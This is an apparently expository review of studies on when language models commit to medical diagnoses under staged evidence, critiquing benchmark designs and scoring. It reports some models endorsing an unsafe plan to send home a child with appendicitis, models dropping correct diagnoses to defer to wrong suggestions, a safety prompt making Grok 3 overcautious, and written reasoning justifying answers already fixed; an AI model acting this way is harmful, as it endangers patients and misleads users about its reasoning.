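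The position of the evidence affected accuracy more clearly in a test with pictures. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, gave models a question and then showed them an image one layer at a time, scoring only the final answer. Qwen3.5-9B got 50 per cent right when the relevant layers came near the end and 33 per cent when they came first. A premature first answer could explain the difference, but so could neglect of earlier turns, which Laban and colleagues saw in their summary task.

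### What the self-correction figure measures

Fang and colleagues report that models changed wrong answers to right ones at up to 10.6 times the rate of the reverse. That figure matches the average of seven ratios for the three commercial models, not the maximum, which is 23.2. The average excludes the eight combinations of commercial model and dataset in which no right answer turned wrong, because their ratios would require dividing by zero.

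The ratio also depends heavily on how many first answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose a model's last answer has nothing to do with its first. If first answers are right with probability *a* and last answers with probability *b*, then

wrong-to-right ÷ right-to-wrong = (1 − a) × b ÷ (a × (1 − b))

If *b* is 0.9, the ratio is 2.25 for a model whose first answers are right 80 per cent of the time and 13.5 for one whose first answers are right 40 per cent of the time. The second model looks six times better at correcting itself only because its first answers were less accurate.

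Dividing each kind of change by the number of answers that could have changed that way gives a clearer picture. The first three columns below are percentages of answered MedQA cases:

| Model | First answer wrong | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Ratio | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 85% | 2% |
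| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 50% | 1% |
| Med42-70B | 61.5 | 34.2 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8 | 9.6 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 15% | 44% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude have similar ratios, but GPT-5-mini corrected 85 per cent of its wrong first answers and Claude only half. Claude usually answered later, so it had less new evidence left with which to correct itself, and its mistakes may have been on harder cases. Med42-70B's ratio is not much lower than theirs, but it gave up right answers at least five times as often. Qwen2.5-3B's revisions did more harm than good.

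Calling these changes "self-correction" also overstates what the models did. They received new facts between their first and last answers, so they probably made most of the corrections because of the new evidence, not because they spotted a flaw in their earlier reasoning.

In the ROUNDS study, models revised their answers without any new clinical facts. After a model had seen the whole case and made a diagnosis, the user told it that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a specific wrong diagnosis. GPT-5-mini ended with 70.5 per cent of MedQA cases right after the neighbours' suggestion and 56.0 per cent after the clinicians'. Every model did worse after the clinicians' suggestion, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. Giving experts more weight is reasonable, but the experts here were always wrong, so the test shows a worst case. Still, the readiness to revise that helped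 strong models in MINT can also lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

A first answer can influence later ones even when a model is free to change it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as a model's own reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. The two versions differed only in that word, so it caused any difference in the second answer's probabilities. The effect appeared in all 22 open models, although for some pairs of questions the first answer pushed the second in the opposite direction. The questions were short and came with no new evidence, so the size of the effect in diagnosis is unknown. In MINT, GPT-5-mini's final answers were almost as accurate with the question first as with the question last, so the effect can't have lowered their accuracy by much.

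### When none of the options is right

MINT always includes the right diagnosis among the options, so a model that waits long enough never has to reject them all. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right option from half of 500 MedQA questions and half of 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a set built from African medical schools. The instructions allowed the five models to abstain, but they still picked a wrong option, which Handler and colleagues call *false action*, in 55 to 81 per cent of the altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82 per cent of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

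They also used two sets of open-ended questions. They chose the first 861 from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring rules written by doctors. Some of these items lacked key information. The other 191 came from doctors who had deliberately tried to draw out unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home on oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan.

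The researchers then repeated all the tests with a safety prompt. For multiple-choice questions, it told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For open questions, it asked the model to express uncertainty and to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate answers before and after the change:

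| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

The prompt helped every model on every test, but all five still gave inappropriate answers to more than half of the adversarial questions. Grok 3 improved most on the altered exam questions, partly by becoming too cautious, since its accuracy on intact questions also fell. The other four models lost only about one point on the intact questions on average. In the main results for the open questions, the judge was GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, though a second AI judge agreed with it fairly well.

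Handler and colleagues describe all these failures as premature closure, but the exam questions mainly test *abstention*, declining to answer when the evidence does not support an answer. Each question arrives complete in one prompt, so waiting would not help. Removing an option leaves the facts about the patient unchanged, and the patient may still have an obvious disease that is no longer on the list. A model could fail this test because it has learned from exams that one option is always right, and still handle staged evidence well.

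The appendicitis example is different again, because the evidence is already strong and the mistake is to go along with an unsafe request. The HealthBench questions with missing information are closest to the subject of MINT. When a question contained no sign of danger, the models answered without seeking clarification in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. When the situation might have been urgent, they failed to recommend urgent care in only 5 to 36 per cent. But the test ends with the model's reply, so it can't show whether the model would have used the missing facts correctly.

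Two related studies suggest that how a model has to answer affects whether it abstains. *CLEAR* (2026) replaced the right option with "none of the above" for 17 models and found that most abstained more often when they reasoned step by step. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change for a newer group of models that had to answer without written reasoning, and found that most had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing.

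### Answers that settle before they appear

All these tests date a commitment from the moment the model writes its answer, but its preference may settle sooner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as whether four numbers add up to an even total, and had it write several lines of working before a last line with the verdict. After each token (a word or part of a word), they calculated how probable the model made each possible ending:

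δ = log P("yes" ending) − log P("no" ending)

A δ of 0 means the two endings are equally likely, and a δ of 2 means "yes" has about an 88 per cent share. The researchers date the commitment to the first token at which δ favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the model never switches sides. The *lead* is the number of tokens between that point and the verdict.

The average lead was 17 to 31 tokens, depending on the version of the task, in responses that reached the verdict after about 37 to 54 tokens. A repeat with stricter formatting reduced the lead to between 3.5 and 13.7 tokens. Some of the lead follows from the task. In the even-number version, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a human reader could also predict the verdict a few tokens early.

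The measure tracks the answer the model will give, right or wrong. In a version that compared two sums, the model settled early on eight wrong answers, with an average lead of 19 tokens. The commitment is also much easier to identify afterwards than as it happens. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that treated the answer as settled once δ was large and had favoured the same side for three tokens. On the even-number questions, the rule was right only about half the time, because even strong preferences often switched sides later.

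Other methods suggest that models often settle on an answer early, but that this depends on the difficulty of the question. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer. Its answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly needed recall, they could predict the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions improved more gradually as the reasoning continued, which suggests that much of the reasoning helped the model reach its answer.

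A model's answer can sometimes be predicted before its reasoning starts. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity just before the first word of reasoning, and on most tasks these predicted the final answer well. Changing the activity in the direction the classifier had found often reversed the answer, so the early signal influenced the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for decisions about whether to use a software tool. Their interventions changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

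In all of these experiments, the models had the whole question from the start, so settling on an answer early was not necessarily premature. In a staged test, a model that replies "wait" may already strongly favour one diagnosis, and a model that lists alternatives in its reasoning may have stopped weighing them. To find out when a model settled on an answer, evaluators have to measure how strongly it favours each candidate at every stage, as well as record the turn on which it first answers.

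## Keeping several explanations open

If a model has dropped the right diagnosis, later evidence has to make the model reconsider it as well as support it. Evaluators have three main ways to find out how many explanations a model is still considering.

The simplest way to check whether a model is keeping several explanations open is to ask for a *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could still explain a patient's findings. Doctors already write these lists, but a model will produce one on request whether or not it was weighing alternatives, so which diagnoses it includes can be more informative than how many. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses OpenAI's o1-preview included at triage, when it had only the patient's first presentation.

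Evaluators can also measure the probability *p* that a model gives each candidate and convert the results into an effective number of hypotheses:

N = 1 ÷ (sum of p² over all candidates)

N is 3 when three candidates are equally likely and 1 when one candidate has all the probability. In the earlier example with hypotheses A, B and C, N correctly falls from 2.6 before any evidence to 1.7 after the first finding, as Bayes' rule requires. A model whose N fell to 1.1 after the same finding would have narrowed its options too far. The measure applies only when exactly one candidate is true, so it doesn't work for a patient with two diseases.

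The third approach is to present one new finding and ask how much it changes the model's judgement of a diagnosis. Evaluators can compare that change with experts' judgement without needing a probability for every disease. But if they ask about only one diagnosis, they learn nothing about how the model judges the alternatives.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) used the first approach and concludes that language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The researchers took 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and presented them in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4. The questions fell into five groups: differential diagnosis, tests to order, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous. Each model worked through every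 case three times, giving 16,254 responses in total, or 258 per model per run.

The questions were select-all-that-apply, and medical students compared the models' free-text answers with the manual's key. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but the failure rate on differential diagnosis often exceeded 0.80. These figures are compatible because accuracy allowed partial credit, while any answer that was not completely right counted as a failure.

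Suppose a question has six options, four of them correct. A model that selects all four and one wrong option fails, even though it handled five of the six options correctly. A model that selects only one of the correct options also fails. If a model handles each option correctly 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 18 per cent of the time (0.75⁶), so its accuracy is 0.75 and its failure rate is 0.82. These are close to the real figures, since the medical website Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on the differential questions at around 75 per cent.

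Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, exaggerates the contrast between final diagnoses and differentials. It reports that models reached a correct final diagnosis "more than 90% of the time" but failed on more than 80 per cent of differentials. The first figure seems to allow partial credit, unlike the second. Without partial credit, models failed on up to 40 per cent of final diagnoses, as Peter Attia MD notes. Differentials were still clearly harder. In a regression on partial-credit accuracy, Rao and colleagues found that models scored about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses.

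### The PrIME-LLM score

To summarise each model's performance, Rao and colleagues introduced the PrIME-LLM score. They plot a model's accuracy on the five kinds of question along five spokes of a wheel, join the points into a polygon and divide its area by that of a perfect polygon. If the spokes are evenly spaced and the accuracies, in order around the wheel, are *a* to *e*, the score is:

PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

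The purpose was to reward balanced competence and expose weak spots that an average would hide. The formula does little of this, as some invented scores show:

| Accuracies, in order around the wheel | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.810 |
| 0.50, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.800 |
| 0.75, 1, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.800 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.813 |

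A model that gets half credit in one area scores just one point lower than a perfectly balanced model. If its two weak areas are next to each other on the wheel, it can score slightly higher than the balanced model. The order of the spokes therefore affects the result, although it has no medical meaning.

The formula mainly squares the average. Balanced models with accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 would score 0.66 and 0.81, so a gap of 9 points becomes one of 15. The actual scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The models ranked almost identically on accuracy and the combined score, with a correlation of 0.98, although Rao and colleagues present the wider spread in scores as evidence that accuracy hides important differences. The accuracies for each kind of question are more useful than the combined score.

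### Whether the models collapsed

A model that listed too many conditions would fail just as often as one that listed too few, so the high failure rate does not show that models settled on one diagnosis too soon. To show that, the researchers would have to count the correct diagnoses that models left out separately from the wrong ones they added.

The design also makes it hard to tell what causes the gap. The model is asked for a differential early, when it has little evidence, and that question usually has several right answers. It is asked for the final diagnosis later, when it has more evidence and there are probably fewer right answers. Asking for the best single diagnosis at the start and a full differential at the end would help separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the question.

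Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, so their results are a baseline and not the best these models could do. The eleven models they classed as optimised for reasoning had an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the other ten. All 21 models are now at least one generation old.

The article also contrasts the models with clinicians, who it says "preserve uncertainty" and refine their lists as they learn more. But no clinicians took the test, and the researchers state that they did not design it for such comparisons. The diagnostic errors that Graber and colleagues examined show that doctors often fall short of that description.

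The models look better in studies that did include doctors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the later version of the work by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, tested o1-preview on 76 emergency cases. At triage, the model's differentials included a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 per cent of cases, against 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for physicians. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. AMIE's first ten suggestions included the right diagnosis in 59.1 per cent of cases, compared with 33.6 per cent for clinicians working without assistance.

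These scores have the opposite weakness to Rao's, because a model that includes the right diagnosis loses no points for the other nine it lists. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post by allenlimd, raises a similar objection to another part of the *Science* paper. The paper's scoring guide for treatment decisions gave points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests, which favours whoever lists the most. The physician comparisons therefore count against the idea that models are unusually bad at suggesting early diagnoses, but they don't show that models weigh the alternatives well.

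No journal seems to have published a formal reply to Rao's article. The general practitioner Susana Manso García praised the study's methods in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, but noted that the cases were public and may have been in the models' training data. She also pointed out that scoring by medical students is partly subjective and that few researchers have validated the new metric.

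### The same question at every stage

In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid one of these problems by asking the same kind of question at each stage. They split 1,238 MedQA exam questions into the sections of a medical record, such as present illness, physical examination and laboratory results, and kept 305 of the resulting 3,078 stepwise problems for testing. At each stage, the model lists the suspected disorders. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 680 of the exam questions, and reviewers with medical training corrected drafts by DeepSeek-R1 for the other 558.

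The score, F1, takes account of both omissions and additions. *Precision* is the share of named disorders that are right, and *recall* is the share of reference disorders that the model names:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.66 at the first step, 0.74 at the second and 0.76 from the third step on. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, 0.56 and 0.57. Scores are therefore still lower at the first step when the kind of question stays the same, but extra evidence may not explain all of the improvement. From the second step on, the prompt includes the physicians' previous answer and their reasons for it. When a new finding doesn't change the answer, a model can score well by copying the previous one.

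Early answers can also fail for being too precise. If the reference answer is "respiratory disorder" and the model names one specific lung disease, the judge marks it as overly specific. The model may have narrowed too soon, or it may just have named the most likely example.

Training results suggest that additions were a larger problem than omissions, at least for two older open models. When Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on their data, the models gave fewer answers that were wrong or pitched at the wrong level, which raised precision by 0.11 to 0.17, while recall hardly changed. If the main fault had been collapse onto a single diagnosis, we would expect recall to have risen too.

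Choi and colleagues then replaced the physicians' earlier answers with the model's own. The F1 of o3-mini fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and in 275 cases where it gave a wrong answer, it never recovered at a later step. They conclude that early errors carry forward and prevent recovery, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the score had already fallen by 0.52 at the first step, when the model had no earlier diagnosis of its own to carry forward. In a separate test on 75 cases, they altered the most recent physician answer, for example by substituting an unrelated diagnosis, and o3-mini's F1 fell by at most 0.05. If false answers from physicians lower the score so little, the model's own wrong answers should not lower it to 0.10. Something else about using the model's own answers probably lowered the scores, so the 0.10 is weak evidence that models cannot abandon a wrong diagnosis.

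### Patients with more than one disease

In CLIMB, the benchmark of simulated consultations, a patient may have up to four conditions at once, so a model that stops after finding one can miss the others. Radiologists call this error *satisfaction of search*. Kesmen and colleagues built the patients by combining findings from several diseases and adding one or two unrelated complaints. They tested six models on cases from two sources, a set of synthetic patient records called DDXPlus and a decision guide for treating children. Each source supplied 200 cases for each number of conditions.

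The main score is again all-or-nothing, since the model must name every condition and add none. These are the results on the DDXPlus cases, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for the complete record and the second for the interview:

| Number of conditions | Gemini-3.8-Flash | GPT-5.6 | Qwen3.8-Flash | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76 / 22 | 30 / 27 | 44 / 14 | 26 / 2 |
| Two | 23 / 8 | 10 / 6 | 22 / 9 | 10 / 2 |
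| Three | 4 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Four | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

Some of the fall from top to bottom occurs because the scoring requires both conditions to be right. If GPT-5.6 solved each condition independently 30 per cent of the time, it would get both right in 9 per cent of cases, close to the actual 10 per cent. The same calculation for Gemini gives 58 per cent, far above its actual 23 per cent. For Gemini, at least, a second condition adds difficulty beyond the stricter scoring.

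The complete record usually contains enough information to identify the conditions. A simple statistical classifier recovered the full set in 79 to 99 per cent of DDXPlus cases. The comparison is demanding because a classifier trained on these synthetic patients can learn how the generator combines diseases, but the result rules out missing evidence as the main explanation. Telling the models how many conditions to look for did not close the gap.

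In an experiment with GPT-5.6, Kesmen and colleagues took patients with two equally severe diseases and ran each consultation twice, once opening with findings from one disease and once with findings from the other. The model identified the disease that came first about twice as often as the other. They describe this as anchoring, but some of the difference may arise because the model was given findings from the first disease and had to request those from the second.

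They also varied the symptoms that followed the first complaint. GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 37 per cent of cases when two of these symptoms fitted only the first disease, and in 51 per cent when they fitted both. Its success with the first disease barely changed, and the share of cases in which it named both rose only from 27 to 32 per cent. So the model could add another diagnosis when a visible finding suggested it, but it still missed at least one of the two diseases in most cases.

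Making GPT-5.6 continue the interview did not help. After twenty questions, its working list contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Kesmen and colleagues call the model a "single-hypothesis tracker" because its questions stayed close to the diagnosis suggested at the start. This is better evidence of narrow thinking than Rao's failure rates. It also shows that counting the diagnoses on a list is not enough, because the list grew while the search remained narrow.

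Many models may be treating the diseases as mutually exclusive when they can occur together. If probabilities must add up to 1, evidence for a second disease lowers the probability of the first. For patients like these, evaluators should ask for a separate probability for each condition, so that two can be high at once.

### How far one finding should change a judgement

Medical schools have long used *script concordance tests* to examine the third kind of evidence, the change in judgement after a new fact. A question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds one finding. The student rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same question. The usual scoring allows for disagreement between them by giving full credit for their most common answer and proportionally less for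 the others. If six experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns full credit, +2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth.

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gave four models 750 such questions from ten collections and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Of the models, GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6 per cent. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

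The published version, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, covered ten models, and o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent. The models tuned for reasoning chose extreme ratings too often, and even the strongest models often failed to recognise findings that should have changed nothing. A model that overreacts could rule out rival explanations too quickly in a staged case. But each question is separate and concerns one hypothesis, so the test can't be used to check whether that happens. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models (2026)* therefore calls the method a "deliberately constrained proxy" for belief revision.

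*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to whole cases. Its 194 cases are based on real emergency-room notes, and each has three to five possible diagnoses. After every new finding, the model rates how the finding affects a diagnosis and ranks all the candidates again. This shows how strongly the model reacts to each finding and whether the alternatives keep their rank.

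Even doctors found the ratings difficult. Two emergency physicians chose the same rating only 52.6 per cent of the time, although their final rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77. The best of eight models had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. Extra reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without its thinking mode, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the candidates slightly worse with it. Each of these comparisons uses the same model in both modes, so it isolates the effect of reasoning better than Rao's comparison between different models.

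Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models all the evidence at once and asked for the most likely diagnosis from the same kind of list. Seven of the eight models were more accurate when the evidence came in stages. GPT-5.2 rose from 61.3 per cent with all the evidence at once to 69.6 per cent in stages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 53.6 to 68.0, while the small model Phi-4 fell from 53.1 to 49.5. The researchers suggest that early ranking errors accumulate over a case, but that would normally make models less accurate in the staged version.

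Having to rank every candidate after each finding may have kept the models from neglecting the alternatives. The two conditions also required different kinds of answers, so the comparison can't confirm this. Evaluators could test it by staging the same cases twice, once with a new ranking after every finding and once with a diagnosis only at the end.

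## Measuring whether a model stopped at the right time

Keeping several diagnoses open helps only if the model settles on one at the right time. Unlike MINT, Feng and colleagues' staged-release benchmark MedEVM marks the point in each of its 1,050 cases at which the evidence becomes sufficient for a diagnosis.

### Marking the sufficiency point

The cases come from a pool of 75,434 published case reports. After discarding incomplete ones, the researchers kept each report's observations in their original order and removed the diagnosis and everything that happened after it. GPT-5.4 then supplied nine wrong diagnoses per case. Each wrong diagnosis had to share at least three symptoms or signs with the case, and some finding in the report had to rule it out.

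The tested model gets one observation per turn, with instructions to wait until the evidence rules out all but one candidate and then answer immediately. Its first answer is final, and a model that is still waiting after the last observation fails the case.

Let C(t) be the set of candidates still compatible with the evidence up to turn t, and y* the right diagnosis. The sufficiency point is then

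t* = the smallest t for which C(t) = {y*}

At each turn, s is 1 if the sufficiency point has arrived and 0 if it has not, and c is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it waits. There are two possible timing errors:

premature error = c × (1 − s)

delayed error = (1 − c) × s

The following example adapts one of the benchmark's cases, cut down to five turns and two candidates, a fungus ball in the middle ear and fluid behind the eardrum:

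| Turn | Observation | Candidates left | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hearing in the right ear has faded over a year | Both | 0 |
| 2 | The eardrum is dull and thick | Both | 0 |
| 3 | Surgeons find muddy, clay-like material in the middle ear | Both | 0 |
| 4 | A microscope shows a tangle of fungal threads | Fungus ball | 1 |
| 5 | The small bones of the ear look intact | Fungus ball | 1 |

The sufficiency point is turn 4. Five models that behaved differently would get these scores:

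| What the model does | Premature errors | Delayed errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "fungus ball" on turn 2 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Answers "fungus ball" on turn 4 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Answers "fluid" on turn 4 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Answers "fungus ball" on turn 5 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Never answers | 0 | 2 | None |

The model in the top row made a lucky guess. The evidence available on turn 2 doesn't distinguish this patient from one with fluid behind the eardrum. A model that answers "fungus ball" on that evidence would give both patients the same diagnosis and be wrong about one. If the test includes only the first patient, the model gets full credit for accuracy. Such guesses were common. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the better models tested, answered 384 cases early and got 47 per cent right, so it made about 180 correct diagnoses without enough evidence.

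This definition is stricter than one that weighs the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks. An answer that is 95 per cent likely to be right still counts as premature if one other answer remains possible. That is defensible in MedEVM, where waiting has no drawbacks, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency.

### When nine models answered

Feng and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, whose internal probabilities they could read. The table gives the percentage of cases each model answered before, at and after the sufficiency point. The last column comes from a repeat of the test with thinking mode on, in which seven of the models reasoned at length before each decision.

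| Model | Early | At the point | Late | Never | Early with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 97.3 |
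| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 30.9 | – |

Without thinking mode, early answers ranged from 15.8 to 99.1 per cent of cases. The early and late columns are not directly comparable, because the sufficiency point falls, on average, on turn 21.3 of 25.6. A model that answered on a random turn would be early about four times in five and would have only about four turns to be late.

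DeepSeek and the two Kimi models answered too early least often, but they left about a third of cases unanswered. The prompt may be partly responsible. It doesn't indicate which observation is the last or that an unanswered case counts as a failure, so a model may have been waiting for more evidence when there was none left.

With thinking mode on, the seven models answered early in 94.1 to 99.7 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell sharply in six of them, including Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek, and fell most in Qwen3-32B, from 59.2 to 13.9 per cent. These figures cover only the cases a model answered, so they overstate the accuracy of models that often don't answer. If unanswered cases count as errors, DeepSeek's accuracy falls from about 44 to 28 per cent, rather than from 70.5 to 28.5, and Qwen3-32B's falls from 48 to 14.

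Other work supports the direction of this effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, that declined to answer a factual question after brief reasoning but reached a confident wrong answer after longer reasoning. However, that model had no further evidence to wait for.

The size of the effect may be specific to MedEVM. Models that had behaved very differently all ended up answering early in nearly every case, which suggests that something in the shared set-up contributed. The researchers used one decision rule throughout, which includes the advice that this is "not a real clinical workup" and that the model need not see every piece of evidence. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify stopping under this rule. Testing several prompts and answer formats would show how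 much of the increase comes from the reasoning itself.

### Shuffled evidence and false leads

If a model waits for enough evidence, the order of the earlier observations should make little difference. To test this, Feng and colleagues shuffled the observations before the sufficiency point in up to four ways per case, leaving the decisive observation in place. Even together, the earlier observations did not settle the case, so reordering them could not settle it sooner.

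The outcome changed in 29.0 to 52.9 per cent of comparisons, meaning that the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two versions. Much of this follows from answering early, because a model that answers on turn 5 has seen different facts in each version. When a model reached the sufficiency point both times, and so had the same facts, the outcome changed in only 6.2 to 20.6 per cent of comparisons. (This leaves out Qwen3-8B, which waited that long in just seven cases.)

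Even those changes may partly reflect general instability. In a separate control, the researchers kept the evidence and the list of diagnoses the same and only reassigned the letters A to J, which changed 9.7 to 28.8 per cent of outcomes. Order does seem to matter, but the headline range overstates its effect.

The researchers also planted false leads in 318 cases. They wrote a weak and a strong version of each lead, both pointing to the same wrong diagnosis. In the fungus-ball case, for example, they added a pressure test that suggested fluid behind the eardrum. The microscope finding still establishes the correct diagnosis when it arrives.

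When the false lead came early, accuracy was 1.0 to 26.7 points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. The total harm could be larger, since this comparison doesn't include a version with no false lead. Qwen3-8B lost the least, but only because it usually answered so early, and so often wrongly, that its accuracy had little room to fall.

Some of this reaction is reasonable. A test that suggests fluid should make fluid more likely until the microscope finding arrives, but it is a mistake to give a final answer on that basis. Reacting to false leads planted after the decisive finding is harder to defend. In one case, an X-ray had already shown dye passing from a woman's fallopian tube into her bowel, which established an abnormal connection between them. The false lead, an inflamed cervix, doesn't explain that. Yet across the cases with late false leads, models ranked the right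 diagnosis first 3.9 to 17.9 points less often with the strong version of the false lead than with the weak one, even after seeing all the evidence.

### Knowing the answer but mistiming it

A model might answer too early because it doesn't know which finding would settle the case, or because it knows but doesn't wait for it. To separate these explanations, Feng and colleagues copied the conversation at each turn and added the start of an answer, stopping just before the option letter. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each of the ten letters and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if C has a probability of 0.24 and the ten letters total 0.60, C's rescaled probability is 0.40.

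In cases still open at the sufficiency point, the right diagnosis had an average share of 0.70 to 0.86, depending on the model. This average excludes every case the model had already answered, so it is weak evidence about the early answers. In a more informative test, the researchers took cases that a model had answered early and wrongly, and gave it the evidence up to the sufficiency point without its old answer. The right diagnosis now ranked first in 49.2 to 78.4 per cent of these cases. So in roughly half or more of them, the model could have recognised the disease if it had kept waiting, but in the rest, waiting alone would not have been enough.

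The probe is less informative with thinking mode on, because it comes after the model's written reasoning and largely repeats the conclusion reached there. For example, Qwen3-8B gave the right diagnosis an average share of 11.5 per cent when it answered, almost the same as its accuracy of 11.3 per cent.

To measure how much answering early lowered accuracy, the researchers reran every case that a model had answered too soon and turned each attempt to answer before the sufficiency point into a wait. After that point, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, and only 1.9 to 6.2 per cent of them changed from right to wrong. The gain over the whole benchmark depended on how often a model had answered early. It was 44.9 points for Qwen3-8B but 5.3 for each of the Kimi models.

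This intervention relies on the annotated sufficiency point, which nobody has for a new patient, so it can measure the errors caused by answering too early but can't prevent them in practice. It also shows how many errors have another cause, since the models failed 17 to 44 per cent of these cases even when they had to wait.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a similar gap between judgement and action outside medicine, except that their models waited too long. They gave AI agents factual questions and a search tool that had silently failed and returned only irrelevant text. The agents called these results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most kept searching. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, yet it then answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer at that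 point, it got 114 right.

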